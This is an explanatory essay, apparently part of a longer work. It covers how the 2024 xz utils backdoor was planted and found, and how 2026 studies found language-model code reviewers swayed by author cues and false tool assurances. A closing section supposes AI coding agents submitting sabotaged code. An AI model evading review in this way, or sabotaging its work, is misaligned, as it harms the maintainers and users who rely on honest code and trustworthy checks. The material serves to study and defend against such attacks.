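The Minnesota researchers sent their faulty patches under names that kernel developers didn't know. Whoever put a backdoor into xz utils, a set of file compression tools, had already contributed to the project for more than two years and become one of its two maintainers. The harmful versions had reached test editions of several Linux distributions before Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, traced slow logins to them. He published the finding on 29 March 2024 in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, a message to a security mailing list.

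### A compression library inside the login service

Lasse Collin, a programmer in Finland, designed the .xz file format with some helpers between 2005 and 2008. Files in this format are about 70% of the size of those made by gzip, an older tool, according to Russ Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024). Many projects adopted the format, including the Linux kernel. Other programs can read and write it through liblzma, a library that comes with xz utils.

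Collin maintained all this alone, in his spare time and without pay. Patches from other people often waited a long time. *Free software's not-so-eXZellent adventure* (Corbet, 2024) describes such delays as common in projects like this one.

The attacker's target was OpenSSH, the program that administrators use to log in to remote computers. Its developers didn't use liblzma, but Debian, Fedora and several other distributions modified OpenSSH to notify systemd, the program that starts and manages services, when it was ready. The modified version loaded a systemd library, which at the time loaded liblzma. Anyone who controlled liblzma could therefore run code inside the program that controls who can log in, and a reviewer who read every line of OpenSSH would have found nothing wrong. Distributions that left OpenSSH unmodified, such as Arch Linux and Gentoo, weren't exposed in this way.

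### From first patch to maintainer

On 29 October 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan sent the xz mailing list a patch that added a small settings file for text editors. More harmless patches followed, and Collin first merged one in February 2022. In April an account called Jigar Kumar began complaining that Tan's latest patch was still waiting. In May an account called Dennis Ens asked whether anyone still maintained the Java version of xz. Collin apologised for being slow and mentioned that Tan had been helping him off the list and might get a bigger role.

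The complaints became harsher in June. Kumar wrote that nothing would progress without a new maintainer. Collin answered that he hadn't lost interest, but that long-term mental health issues and some other things limited what he could do. He added that xz was "an unpaid hobby project". Ens offered sympathy, told him "the community desires more" and suggested he hand over one of the two versions. On 29 June, Collin wrote that Tan was "practically a co-maintainer already".

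Kumar and Ens were probably invented. Russ Cox cites the journalist Brian Krebs's observation that many of the email addresses involved never appeared elsewhere online, even in leaked data. Securelist's *Assessing the Y, and How, of the XZ Utils incident*, from the security company Kaspersky, adds that Tan, Kumar and Ens made similar spelling and grammar mistakes.

By the end of 2022, Tan was merging changes directly. Russ Cox lists version 5.4.2, from March 2023, as Tan's first release, but Collin writes in his review of Tan's work, on the website of his project Tukaani, that he built and signed that package himself. Tan built the packages from 5.4.3 onwards and gained control of the xz web page in January 2024.

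*Wolves in the Repository* (Przymus and Durieux, 2025) analysed Tan's whole record in the project. Tan mostly contributed documentation and translations rather than code, but also reviewed other people's patches, answered questions and announced releases. Only eight commits, all from 2024, were malicious, among hundreds of harmless ones. A reviewer who checked a random tenth of Tan's commits perfectly would still have had about a 43% chance of missing all eight.

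### The releases of February and March 2024

| Date in 2024 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 22 January | Tan makes the first commit that prepares for the backdoor |
| 23 February | Tan adds test files containing hidden code |
| 24 February | Tan releases version 5.6.0 |
| 26 February | Debian adds 5.6.0 to its development edition |
| 4 March | Red Hat distributions start seeing memory errors in liblzma |
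| 9 March | Tan replaces the test files and releases version 5.6.1 |
| 25 March | An account called Hans Jansen asks Debian to adopt 5.6.1 |
| 27 March | Debian adopts it |
| 28 March | Freund privately warns Debian and other distributions |
| 29 March | Freund publishes the finding |

The backdoor would have let anyone with a particular secret key run commands on an affected computer without logging in. It reached Debian's development and testing editions, openSUSE Tumbleweed, and pre-release versions of Fedora. Przymus and Durieux knew of no case in which anyone had used it, and FOSS Force (2026) reported in July that there had been no confirmed reports of widespread exploitation.

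Other accounts with no known history quickly supported Jansen's request to Debian. Thorsten Glaser, a Debian contributor, reasonably objected to someone other than the package's regular maintainer making such a large update, but his objection did not address what the update contained. One of the new accounts replied that fixing the memory errors was more urgent than a policy debate, and Debian adopted the new version that day.

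The attacker has not been publicly identified (FOSS Force), and *Half a Second* (Mastronardi, 2026), a book about the incident, argues that this may never change. Corbet thought in 2024 that a state might well have paid for the work, but he called this speculation. People have looked for clues in the time zones recorded with Tan's commits, although a contributor to the Openwall (2024) mailing list pointed out that these are trivial to fake. Some odd entries also have ordinary explanations. For example, Tan recorded one supposedly suspicious commit under Collin's name by agreement with him, because Collin had written much of the change.

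Kaspersky's researchers suggest that a small team could have planned everything from the start, or one person could have used all the identities. Tan could also have been an honest maintainer whom a team manipulated in early 2024. In that case, the earlier complaints from Kumar and Ens were a coincidence, and Tan's years of good work weren't a plan to earn trust. This third possibility seems less likely, because Kumar and Ens left so little trace anywhere else. In all three cases, Tan got the access that the attack needed by doing good work.

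### Ordinary changes, test files and release packages

Some of the suspicious changes were ordinary source code that anyone could have read. In 2021, Tan edited libarchive, a library for handling archive files, and replaced one function with a less secure variant. No one noticed the change at the time, according to a news report quoted in Schneier on Security's *XZ Utils Backdoor* (2024). Maste (2024), in *tar*, applied the correction to the FreeBSD operating system two days after Freund's message, adding three lines and removing two. But the original edit may not have been part of an attack. According to a report to Gentoo (2024) that asked for the same correction, there was no known attack or direct threat from the edit.

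A change in late February 2024 was certainly sabotage. Landlock is a Linux feature that limits what a program can do, which reduces the damage an attacker can do by taking it over. One of the scripts for building xz tested for Landlock by trying to compile a few lines of C. Tan's change put a stray full stop at the start of a line, so the test could never compile and the script always treated Landlock as unsupported.

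The project's history lists Collin as the committer of this change. Russ Cox thinks Collin probably missed the full stop, and Collin's later review found no sign that anyone had faked a committer's name. A developer writing at bentsukun.ch (2024) asked readers whether they would have spotted the full stop, and many probably wouldn't have. The sabotage also caused no visible failure, because the script treated a broken test the same way as a computer without Landlock. A project could guard against this by running the script on a computer known to support Landlock and checking that the script detects it.

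In June 2023, Hans Jansen, the account that later lobbied Debian, submitted another routine-looking change. It let xz choose the fastest version of a function for the computer it was running on, and the backdoor later used this mechanism to take control early. Collin reworked part of the change and Tan merged it. Przymus and Durieux consider it unclear whether the contribution was genuine. A reviewer could have understood every line and still approved it, because it worked as described.

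Tan hid the main part of the backdoor, in scrambled form, in two new test files, which nobody reads as code. A compression library needs unusual and damaged files for its tests, and a note in the xz repository, written long before Tan arrived, explained that many of these files were made by hand and had no source in a more readable form. Freund noted that no test in version 5.6.0 used the two new files, but Collin points out that a test script automatically tries to decompress every file in that folder. Either way, someone who opened them would have seen what looked like meaningless data, as in many of the other test files.

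The last piece was only in the release packages. Distributions often build a program from a tarball, a package prepared by the program's maintainer, rather than directly from the public repository. Tarballs normally contain some files that the repository doesn't, such as generated build scripts and updated translations. In xz 5.6.0 and 5.6.1, one of these build scripts had an added line that began extracting the backdoor from the test files. The test files were harmless without that line, and it was never in the repository, so even a perfect review of every commit would have missed it.

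In 2003, a missing approval record exposed the attempt to tamper with Linux. The xz releases had no such gap, because Tan, the usual release manager, had signed them. The signatures correctly showed that the packages came from Tan.

### How slow logins exposed the backdoor

Freund, who works on the PostgreSQL database, had noticed over several weeks that logins through OpenSSH were using a lot of processor time on computers running Debian's development edition. He had also seen errors from Valgrind, which checks how a program uses memory, much as the address sanitizer in Wheeler's study does. He timed a login attempt with a made-up username at about 0.8 seconds with the new liblzma and 0.3 seconds without it.

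Freund compared the processor's activity with and without the backdoor active, and traced the difference to liblzma. He found the hidden code by asking why a compression library was doing so much work during a login, and only then looked into where the code came from. At first he thought someone had tampered with Debian's package, but the problem was in the original xz releases. He described himself as neither a security researcher nor a reverse engineer.

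This was a check on behaviour, since Freund noticed how much time and memory the program used. The appearance of the source code and the name on the release couldn't hide the delay.

But someone still has to investigate alarms about behaviour. Valgrind errors had appeared in Red Hat's distributions by 4 March, more than three weeks before Freund's warning. Tan responded with a commit that claimed to fix them, which Russ Cox calls a misdirection, and then with new test files that contained the real fix. Tan said the new files would be easier to reproduce in future, which sounds like good practice. The errors were a real warning, but people accepted an explanation from the person who had caused them. Jansen and the accounts supporting him then cited the same errors to urge Debian to update quickly. An independent developer should investigate an unexplained error in a sensitive program, even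 if its maintainer offers a fix.

Freund's discovery was also lucky, because he might not have noticed a faster backdoor. Corbet agreed that luck played a large part, but also credited a community with skilled, curious developers and software that lets them find out why something behaves strangely. Both luck and the community seem to have mattered. Still, nobody had planned a test that would catch this backdoor, so its discovery is weak evidence of how often similar ones go undetected.

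### Trust, workload and places nobody reviewed

Trust clearly mattered, but its main effect was not to make Collin careless about Tan's code. His review notes on Tan's commits from December 2022 onwards mention many corrections. In early 2023 he tidied Tan's tests, fixed a memory leak in one of them and reverted another change he disliked. Later that year he spotted a bug Tan had introduced. Because Tan "kept insisting on them", he also gave in on some additions he considered useless. He wrote these notes after the attack, but many refer to fixes he had made at the time.

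More importantly, trust gave Tan the power to build and sign releases. Collin questioned one of Tan's packages, version 5.4.5, because its file ownership and permissions were wrong. Tan wouldn't admit to a simple mistake, although Collin thought that would have been the easiest way to end his questions. Collin then compared the package with one he had built himself, found nothing else wrong and allowed the release. The same comparison for version 5.6.0 would probably have shown the altered build script, but he would still have had to recognise that the difference was harmful.

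Scrutiny follows reputation, as the response to one set of kernel patches shows. Shortly before the disclosure, Collin sent the kernel developers patches that, among other things, named Tan as a maintainer of the kernel's xz code. Corbet found them innocuous on their face. On the day Freund published his message, Ivan Delalande replied that he hoped the patches would now get extra scrutiny. He wanted a closer look at the same text because the reputation of someone connected with it had changed.

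Workload explains fairly well why Collin accepted a second maintainer. In *Backdoor in XZ Utils That Almost Happened* (Schneier on Security), Bruce Schneier calls the episode a systems problem and stresses that Collin was not to blame. Corbet thinks overwork can be overemphasized, because well-paid maintainers with plenty of time also welcome capable help. A patient attacker could probably have reached a position of trust in many other projects. Workload explains the missed flaws less well, since Collin evidently spent a lot of time on Tan's code. More time might have helped him spot the full stop, but the test files would still have been unreadable.

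Nobody saw the core of the backdoor, probably because it was in places nobody reviewed. Its code was in binary files, and the line that activated it was in packages that people didn't routinely compare with the repository. Collin wrote in his notes that he also never reviewed anything in the folder that holds the project's GitHub settings. There is no evidence that Tan hid anything there, but the omission shows that a careful maintainer can leave whole areas unchecked.

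### What is left for style to explain

Stylistic conformity explains much less about the xz case than it might seem to. Tan's harmless code often didn't match Collin's preferences, and Collin kept adjusting it. Tan became a maintainer anyway, apparently by being useful for a long time. If perfect style had mattered, these corrections should have slowed Tan's progress more than they did.

Freund described the script in the release packages as fairly obfuscated. Anyone who tried to follow it would have had good reason to be suspicious, although build scripts of this type are hard to read even when they are harmless. Corbet asked why projects still use old build systems that almost nobody understands, and how to get better review of code that "makes eyes glaze over". This problem is nearly the opposite of the worry about tidy code, because people avoid these files when they are unpleasant to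 read.

Looking conventional probably helped some of the eight commits escape notice. Collin notes that the first commit that prepared for the backdoor, in January 2024, was very similar to the code next to it for another type of processor. A reader who knew that code would have had little reason to look more closely. It is less clear whether convention helped hide the stray full stop. The line containing it broke the rules of the language, but the surrounding change had an ordinary purpose that the maintainers had already discussed. A reader who expected a sensible fix could easily have overlooked the full stop.

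The test files and release packages also matched people's expectations about what kinds of file they would find. Binary test files are normal for a compression library, and extra build scripts are normal in a tarball. This may explain why nobody opened the files, but rewriting the project's style rules on naming, layout or idiom wouldn't have changed what people expected. The attack would probably have got about as far if Tan's source code had been somewhat less conventional, but it would probably have failed if someone else had built the releases.

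### Changes after the disclosure

Arch Linux acted at once, switching to building xz from the repository on 28 March 2024. Haiku, another operating system, made a similar change two days later. Building from the repository removes the place where Tan put the activating line. An attacker with Tan's access could still put such a line in the repository, but reviewers would have a chance to see it there.

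Collin spent two months reviewing Tan's work and published clean releases on 29 May. He removed the mechanism Jansen had contributed, and wrote in his notes that packages after 5.6.1 would no longer include ready-made documentation, partly to reduce the number of generated files. The eight malicious commits remain in the project's history. According to Tukaani's *xz backdoor*, they are harmless without the missing line, though they can set off antivirus software.

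Comparing every release with its repository is difficult to use as a safeguard because the two often differ for harmless reasons. Even in Tan's clean releases, Collin found updated translation files and a generated list of changes. In February 2026, *On the Variability of Source Code in Maven Package Rebuilds* reported a similar problem with Java packages. Of the 28 packages checked, 23 included at least one source file that was missing from the repository. A check that rejected every package with such a difference would have stopped most of them. The sample is small, but it suggests that projects need to reduce or explain their generated files before this check becomes practical.

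Reproducible builds address a related problem, tampering during the build. A build is reproducible if different people who start from the same source get exactly the same program, so a mismatch can reveal tampering. But if everyone starts from a tarball that already contains the backdoor, they will all produce the same backdoored program. The method would help against an attack like this one only if the people checking started from the repository.

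For *A Study of Malware Prevention in Linux Distributions*, Vu, Dunlap and colleagues (2024) interviewed seven maintainers from five distributions and found that they had mostly worked on reproducible builds. Only one of the five distributions, Wolfi, actively scanned its packages for malicious code, and three of the researchers worked for the company that maintains it. The others may have had good reason not to do so, because most of the six open-source scanners the researchers tested raised many false alarms and rarely found the malicious packages.

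Looking for changes in the compiled program may be more promising, since the compiled library contains the backdoor wherever its source was hidden. *Binary Diff Summarization using Large Language Models* (September 2025) described a test in which two OpenAI models summarised the differences between liblzma in version 5.6.0 and in an earlier version. GPT-5 classified the changes as malicious from either model's summaries. The smaller GPT-5 mini classified them as malicious from GPT-5's summaries but harmless from its own. The result is encouraging for GPT-5, but xz was already a famous case, so the models may have recognised it. A test on one malicious update also can't show how often the models would flag harmless updates.

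Developers have also tried to make such attacks harder. Przymus and Durieux report that the systemd project is reducing the number of libraries it depends on. Work to stop systemd's library from automatically loading liblzma began before anyone discovered the backdoor, and Russ Cox thinks this change would have defeated the attack. The developers of Autoconf, a tool that generates build scripts, are adding checks for syntax errors in test programs like the one that Tan broke. These changes address known weaknesses, but an attacker could exploit others. In *Not In My Git Yard*, Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli (2026) say that open-source projects still have too few systematic defences. They don't claim that Lily, their behaviour-checking tool, would have stopped the xz attack.

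Xz has more help than before. A long-term contributor became its second main maintainer, and Przymus and Durieux found the project more active than it had been before Tan arrived. Collin also opened a donations account in January 2025. But xz received this support after becoming famous. Mastronardi wrote in July 2026 that large companies pay for much of the work on prominent projects such as the Linux kernel, while many small projects that other software depends on still rely on a few overstretched volunteers.

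## Automated reviewers and behaviour-based checks, 2025 and 2026

A language model can read every patch within minutes and doesn't get tired, which makes it attractive to projects whose reviewers can't keep up. Gushchin and Brewer (2026) write in *Lessons from building Sashiko, an agentic code review system* that code review, rather than writing code, has always limited the speed of large open-source projects. Automated reviewers could ease the shortage of reviewers' time, but they may share other human weaknesses. Because models learn from text that people wrote, they could have learned to check a change less carefully when it looks normal.

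### The same code with a different author

In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) asked eight language models whether pieces of code were safe or vulnerable. Anyone can download five of them (LLaMA 4 Maverick, LLaMA 3.3, DeepSeek V3.1, Qwen3 Coder Next and Mistral Small 3), and the other three (GPT 5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) are commercial. Most of the analysis used 435 pairs of real C and C++ functions from the PrimeVul collection, each consisting of a vulnerable function and its repaired version. The researchers also used 1,242 vulnerable Java functions and 970 vulnerable Python functions from another collection, CleanVul.

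The code stayed the same throughout, and only a sentence or two of accompanying text changed. Each cue had a reassuring version and an alarming one:

| Cue | Example of the reassuring version | Example of the alarming version | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framing of the task | Recognising safe code avoids delays | Missing a flaw can cause a security breach | 33.2% |
| Earlier result | An automated analysis marked the code safe | An automated analysis marked it vulnerable | 23.5% |
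| Author | A principal security engineer | A newly hired junior developer | 18.4% |

The effect is the gap between a model's detection rates with the two versions, divided by its detection rate with a neutral request. If a model catches 60 of 100 flaws with a neutral request, an effect of 33.2% means a gap of about 20 flaws.

Framing affected every model in the expected direction. On the C and C++ code, detection fell by an average of 25 points when the prompt mentioned the benefit of recognising safe code, but hardly changed when it warned about a breach. Asking the models to find violations of secure coding guidelines raised detection by 16 points, while asking them to confirm that the code followed the guidelines lowered it by 3.5. A project that uses a model as a reviewer should therefore ask it to look for problems.

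The author's reputation affected the commercial models much less than the downloadable ones, whose detection rates differed by 18 points on average between the junior developer and the security engineer. GPT 5.2 caught slightly more flaws when told that the security engineer had written the code. Claude's total barely changed, but it caught 12 flaws only with the junior developer's name and 15 only with the engineer's. The researchers interpret this as two opposite effects that cancel out. Some of the variation may be chance, because a model doesn't always give the same answer twice.

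Cues about the author changed detection rates by an average of 17 points for flaws that require reasoning about what the program is doing, such as using memory after releasing it, and by 9 points for flaws with a recognisable pattern. Human reviewers also did better on recognisable patterns, both in Chromium OS and in Braz and colleagues' experiment with SQL injection and the holiday program. If models and people tend to miss the same flaws, adding a model to a human review will help less than their separate detection rates suggest.

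### Flagging less and judging worse

When a model detects fewer vulnerabilities, it may have become less willing to flag any code, or worse at telling vulnerable code from safe code. Suppose a model reads 100 vulnerable functions and 100 safe ones, and flags 60 of the vulnerable ones and 30 of the safe ones. After a reassuring sentence is added, it flags only 45 of the vulnerable ones. If it now flags 15 of the safe ones, it has become less willing to flag code of any kind. If it flags 45 of them, it can no longer tell safe code from vulnerable code.

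Fifteen more flaws get through in both cases, but the remedies differ. If a model flags code too rarely, a project can change the request to make it flag more, though false alarms will also increase. This won't help if the model can't distinguish good code from bad.

Shahriar and colleagues found that cues mostly changed how readily models flagged code as vulnerable. When a cue moved a model's detection rate on PrimeVul by ten points, its false-alarm rate typically moved by about ten points in the same direction (slope 0.994, correlation 0.965).

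However, the models had very little ability at this task to begin with. Half of the PrimeVul functions were vulnerable, so random flags would be right about 50% of the time, and the models' flags were right about 49% to 55% of the time. The study therefore can't show whether these cues would damage the judgement of a model that was good at the task. The task was also hard, since the models saw one function at a time and had to explain their verdicts in ten words or fewer. Newer versions of all three commercial models have since come out.

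False alarms rose almost as much as detections did. Looking harder at a beginner's code might be sensible, but it should not turn up flaws in safe code. GPT 5.2 flagged nine vulnerable functions only when told that the security engineer had written them. In its explanations, it identified the real flaw in two of these, was partly right about two more and was clearly wrong about five. Counting only verdicts would give nine extra detections, but a maintainer who followed the explanations would mostly look in the wrong place.

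There is reason to be more confident in the effect of security instructions on people, because the developers Braz and colleagues tested had to point out the actual flaw. A greater willingness to report problems therefore can't fully explain their improvement.

### Reassurance that ends the search

Reviewers often see the results of other tools. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) tested what models do when those results are wrong. They wrote a static analysis tool that lists the risky operations in a function, the checks that protect each one and any checks that seem to be missing. They then gave models notes in the tool's format, some true and some false. The false notes were either false assurances, which listed a missing check as present, or false alarms, which listed an existing check as missing. A model could refute either kind by reading the function.

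Liu and Gao used 916 PrimeVul pairs, eleven model configurations from four vendors and 16,572 separate audits. They compared false notes with true notes about the same operations, so the presence of notes alone can't explain the differences.

With true notes, the model deepseek-chat caught 75% of 83 vulnerable functions, compared with 64% with false assurances. Liu and Gao then tested seven more models, and false assurances significantly lowered detection in four of them, by 13 to 19 points. False alarms did not significantly lower accuracy in any configuration. For deepseek-chat, they raised the share of repaired functions correctly cleared from 67% with true notes to 79%.

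The models' answers suggest that this happens because an alarm sends the model to a particular line, where it finds the supposedly missing check, while an assurance gives it a reason to move on. In its answers, deepseek-chat disputed 80% of the false alarms but only 28% of the false assurances.

Liu and Gao also asked deepseek-chat, in a separate request, to check each claim against the code. It then refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms. The gap was wider for whole functions, perhaps because it is harder to establish that a check is absent than to find one that exists. Still, the model could refute most false assurances when asked to check them, and it usually hadn't checked them before, much as people tend not to look hard at something that seems fine.

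Across the seven additional models, false assurances moved verdicts an average of 11 points towards their claim, while false alarms moved verdicts 6 points away from theirs. This suggests that false notes do more than change a model's willingness to flag code, since that alone should have made assurances and alarms push verdicts about equally far in opposite directions. Neither kind of note moved the verdicts of kimi-k2.6, the one exception among the seven, but it was a poor reviewer that flagged most functions and correctly cleared only 22% of the repaired ones.

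True notes raised accuracy by only two points, which was not statistically significant. This suggests that a project can pass compiler warnings to a model fairly safely, but should verify any claim that code is safe before the model relies on it.

Rewording the request was an unreliable remedy. Presenting assurances as claims to verify raised deepseek-chat's detection rate from 64% to 82% on one set of functions, but only from 38% to 45% on a fresh set, which could be chance. Liu and Gao had more success when a separate request first checked every claim and the model then saw a list of those the code contradicted. On 300 new pairs, this raised deepseek-chat's detection rate under false assurances from 54% to 66%, without hurting its performance when the assurances were true. The rate for another model, qwen-plus, rose from 78% to 84%, which could also be chance.

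### Judging the code apart from the comments

Text around a change can sway a model's verdict even when the code stays the same, though not every study has found this. Liu and Gao cite work by Thornton in which misleading comments had no significant effect on frontier models (the most capable available) in a test of 100 samples.

Thornton's result may be compatible with the others. Shahriar and colleagues also found that the commercial models mostly resisted cues about the author, and a model may treat a comment differently from a tool's report. A test of 100 samples can miss a modest effect. If misleading comments made a model miss five flaws it would otherwise have caught, and had no other effect, the statistical test used in both 2026 studies would give p = 0.06, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. A very large effect would probably have shown up, so Thornton's result is some evidence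 that the best models are fairly robust to misleading comments.

A project can reduce the risk by having the model judge the code without seeing claims it can't check. Liu and Gao cite the ALIBI study, which found that hiding these claims protected models better than telling them to distrust comments. This method resembles having a second human reviewer read the code without speaking to its author.

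Removing descriptions and comments takes away useful information. A kernel reviewer compares what a patch does with what its author says it should do, and can't do that without the description. A model could instead judge the code alone first and read the description afterwards. Liu and Gao tried this order with their notes. It made true notes somewhat more useful but did little against false assurances, so a person or tool still has to check the claims.

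There is less evidence about the appearance of the code. Shahriar and colleagues mention earlier work in which models tended to overlook subtle bugs in familiar code patterns. Liu and Gao mention findings that small edits can change a model's verdict even when they don't change what the program does. Models therefore probably respond to how code looks. But neither 2026 study held a flaw constant while varying the style around it, so they don't show how much a conventional style matters.

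### Sashiko and the bugs that people had passed

Kernel developers want to know whether an automated reviewer finds bugs that people miss. On 17 March 2026, the Google engineer Roman Gushchin announced Sashiko, a system that reviews every patch sent to the main kernel mailing list and several others. At launch, it used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro model and examined each patch in several stages, from different angles. Google pays for the computing, and the Linux Foundation owns Sashiko's code.

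*Introduce Sashiko (agentic review of Linux kernel changes)* (Gushchin, 2026) reports a test of the Sashiko reviewer on 1,000 recent kernel bugs. When kernel developers fix a bug, they usually add a "Fixes:" line naming the commit that introduced it, so that commit can be found and reviewed again. Sashiko found 53% of the bugs, all of which human reviewers had missed. A couple of months earlier, its rate was in the low 30s.

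Sashiko found 53% of the bugs in a test that included only bugs human reviewers had missed. The figure is most useful as an estimate of what Sashiko adds to human review, and by that standard it is impressive. Gushchin points out that some of the bugs, such as performance problems, were very hard or impossible to spot by reading the code. Sashiko's documentation suggests that the result is, in some sense, already better than human performance, but that comparison is unfair to the reviewers, who scored zero by design because the test left out every bug they had caught.

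The model may have seen some of the repairs in training, though this is less likely because the bugs were recent. The bugs were presumably almost all honest mistakes, so 53% isn't a detection rate for sabotage. The announcement also doesn't report any test of whether a well-known author or a persuasive description affects Sashiko's findings.

Developers have disagreed more about false alarms. Gushchin wrote that Sashiko was rarely completely wrong but sometimes raised too many trivial points. Its documentation puts the false-positive rate "well within 20% range", based on limited manual checks, and describes most false positives as a grey area. The maintainer Andrew Morton wanted to make Sashiko mandatory in reviewing memory-management patches and cited a hit rate of about 60%. According to *What's Actually in a Sashiko Review?* (2026), another maintainer, Lorenzo Stoakes, objected that this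 figure counts reviews rather than individual comments.

A hit rate counted by review can be much higher than one counted by comment. Suppose ten reviews have four comments each, and only six of the reviews contain a correct comment, one each. The hit rate is 60% by review but 15% by comment (6 of 40), and the patch's author has to consider all 40. Neither measure is a false-alarm rate, which would have to be measured on patches known to be correct. Gushchin asked for help in assembling a collection of them.

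In his reply to the announcement, Stoakes thanked the developers but wrote that false positives had to come down "a fair bit" before memory-management developers received Sashiko's reviews by email. The developers of ext4, a Linux file system, were satisfied sooner. They first sent the reviews only to patch authors and the maintainer, then decided to copy them to their whole mailing list, according to the May 2026 message *Re: Stop false review statements*. Both groups could be right about their own code, because Sashiko had good instructions for some parts of the kernel and few for others.

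Sashiko may also give different answers when it reviews the same patch twice, so a clean review is weaker evidence than a passed compiler check. A maintainer who treats a clean review as an assurance risks the mistake that Liu and Gao observed in models. In *Development tools*, Corbet (2026) worried that Google might eventually stop donating the computing, and that by then the community might have let its own ability to review code deteriorate.

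### Comparing the old program with the new one

The tool Lily checks what a program does instead of how its code reads, which avoids the problem of persuasive text. Kokkonis and colleagues presented it in October 2026 at ASE, a software-engineering conference. Lily monitors system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system, for instance to open a file or start another program. For each input, it records the set of system call types the program makes, called the input's profile.

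Lily checks a change as follows:

1. Before the change arrives, a fuzzer runs the existing program and saves inputs that reach new parts of the code.
2. Lily runs these saved inputs on the new version and records their profiles. They show what is normal for the new version.
3. The fuzzer spends ten minutes generating further inputs for the new version.
4. Lily compares the profile of each input that the fuzzer saves with the normal ones. If it matches any of them, Lily treats the input as safe.
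5. If nothing matches, Lily runs the same input on the old version. It raises an alarm only if the old version doesn't produce that unusual profile too.

An alarm therefore needs behaviour that is both new and unusual. Suppose a change makes the program write to a log file every time it runs. The behaviour is new, but it appears in the normal profiles as well, so it causes no alarm. A rare error that makes the program behave oddly is unusual, but if the old version behaves the same way, the change isn't responsible. The researchers tested each half of the rule separately, and neither was nearly as good as the two together:

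| What raises an alarm | False alarms on safe commits | False alarms on safe releases |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual behaviour | 14% | 20% |
| New behaviour | 10% | 58% |
| Behaviour that is both | 0.2% | 4.3% |

After an alarm, Lily reports the input that caused it and the changed lines most likely to be responsible. One test used a backdoor that someone put into vsFTPd, a file-transfer server, in 2011. The infected release differed from the previous one by 1,407 lines in five files, and Lily's report narrowed these to seven, few enough for a maintainer to read carefully.

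The researchers tested one backdoored commit for each of 13 programs and ran Lily 20 times on each commit because fuzzing depends partly on chance. Lily caught the backdoor in 233 of the 260 runs (90%). On 50 backdoored releases, it caught the backdoor in 83% of 1,000 runs. The rate was lower partly because some releases were old and their harnesses, the small programs that connect a fuzzer to the code, were still immature.

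Every backdoor was caught in at least one run, but there were only 13, and repeating the runs doesn't enlarge the sample. If Lily caught only 80% of such backdoors, it would still catch all of a random 13 about one time in 18. Ten of the 13 were artificial, and the researchers had built the collection themselves. Lily needs a working harness, and it looks for backdoors introduced by a change rather than those already in the program. It isn't meant to find other kinds of sabotage, such as a calculation that silently gives the wrong answer.

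The false alarms were concentrated in a few places. The 8,640 runs on safe commits produced 17 false alarms, all from 7 of the 432 commits. PHP accounted for 12 of the 17, mostly because of very large merges. On safe releases, 40 of the 43 false alarms came from two releases of one sound library. The rate for another project could therefore easily be several times higher or lower than the average.

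### How often an alarm would be real

Backdoors are very rare, so even a false-alarm rate of 0.2% can produce far more false alarms than true ones. Suppose one commit in 10,000 contains a backdoor. Lily catches 90% of backdoored commits, so it would raise 0.9 true alarms on average among 10,000 commits. It would also raise about 20 false alarms, which is 0.2% of the other 9,999. About 4% of the alarms would be real.

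| Backdoored commits | True alarms expected | False alarms expected | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.9 | 2 | 31% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9 | 20 | 4% |

Nobody knows the true rate of malicious commits, but for most projects it is probably below one in 10,000. PHP, which suffered a well-known attack in 2021, has had more than 70,000 commits since 2011, nearly all of them presumably harmless.

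A check can be useful even if few of its alarms are real. Twenty false alarms in 10,000 commits are manageable if each report points to a handful of lines. At 15 minutes each, they would take a maintainer five hours. An earlier method that looks for unusual contributor behaviour caught 15 of 19 attacks but had an average false-alarm rate of 10.75%, according to Kokkonis and colleagues. At one attack in 10,000 commits, that would mean more than 1,000 false alarms for each attack, which few projects could investigate. The two methods were tested on mostly different attacks, so their detection rates aren't directly comparable.

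Running Lily again on flagged commits might remove most of its false alarms. The published totals imply that it flagged each safe commit in at most 9 of its 20 runs and each backdoored commit in at least 13. Requiring alarms in more than half of the runs would have separated the two groups perfectly. This rule is fitted to known results, much like the checks Wheeler chose after studying the contest entries, so it would need a test on new commits. It wouldn't have helped with the two sound-library releases, which Lily flagged every time.

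Maintainers would also have to keep taking the alarms seriously. Someone who has investigated 20 false alarms will reasonably expect the next one to be false and may accept the first harmless explanation, as people did with the memory errors in xz.

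## Testing whether reviewers would catch sabotage by AI agents

A coding agent is a language model that can edit files, run programs and open pull requests, usually after a person has given it a task. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026) cites GitHub figures showing that agents were opening more than 17 million pull requests a month on GitHub in June 2026. Presumably nearly all were honest attempts at the task. But an agent could also submit a sabotaged contribution, because someone had tampered with the agent or its training had gone wrong. Whoever reviews its ordinary work would have to catch the sabotage, so it matters how closely people review that work now.

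### How people review agents' changes

Most of the published figures come from AIDev, a dataset of 932,791 pull requests by five agents: OpenAI Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code. Researchers often use only the 33,596 pull requests to projects with at least 100 GitHub stars, which are roughly like bookmarks. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026) describes both sets.

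Acceptance rates depend heavily on the agent and on which pull requests the researchers count. In *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026), projects accepted 83% of Codex's pull requests and 45% of Copilot's. But *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (2026) put Copilot's rate at 68%. It counted only closed pull requests that came from projects with permissive licences and had a review or comment from someone other than the pull request's creator. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) found that projects with at least 500 stars merged 6,774 of 11,048 closed pull requests, or 61%.

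None of these rates measures how carefully anyone read the code. Rejections aren't good evidence of scrutiny either. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites a manual study of rejected agent pull requests, which found that most had failed because reviewers abandoned them, they duplicated other work, or the build or tests failed.

*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that in mid-2025 more than half of the merged agent pull requests in its GitHub sample had received no human review. By early 2026 the share had fallen to about 14%, roughly the same as for pull requests written by people. But for 40.1% of the agent pull requests, the only person who had examined the change was the one who had set the agent to work. The comparable figure for human pull requests was 21.5%.

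When a developer reviews a change they asked an agent to make, it isn't obvious whether to count the review as independent. The developer didn't write the code but probably wants it merged. Agarwal and colleagues found that agents' changes appear to get either more or less independent review than people's changes, depending on how these reviews are counted.

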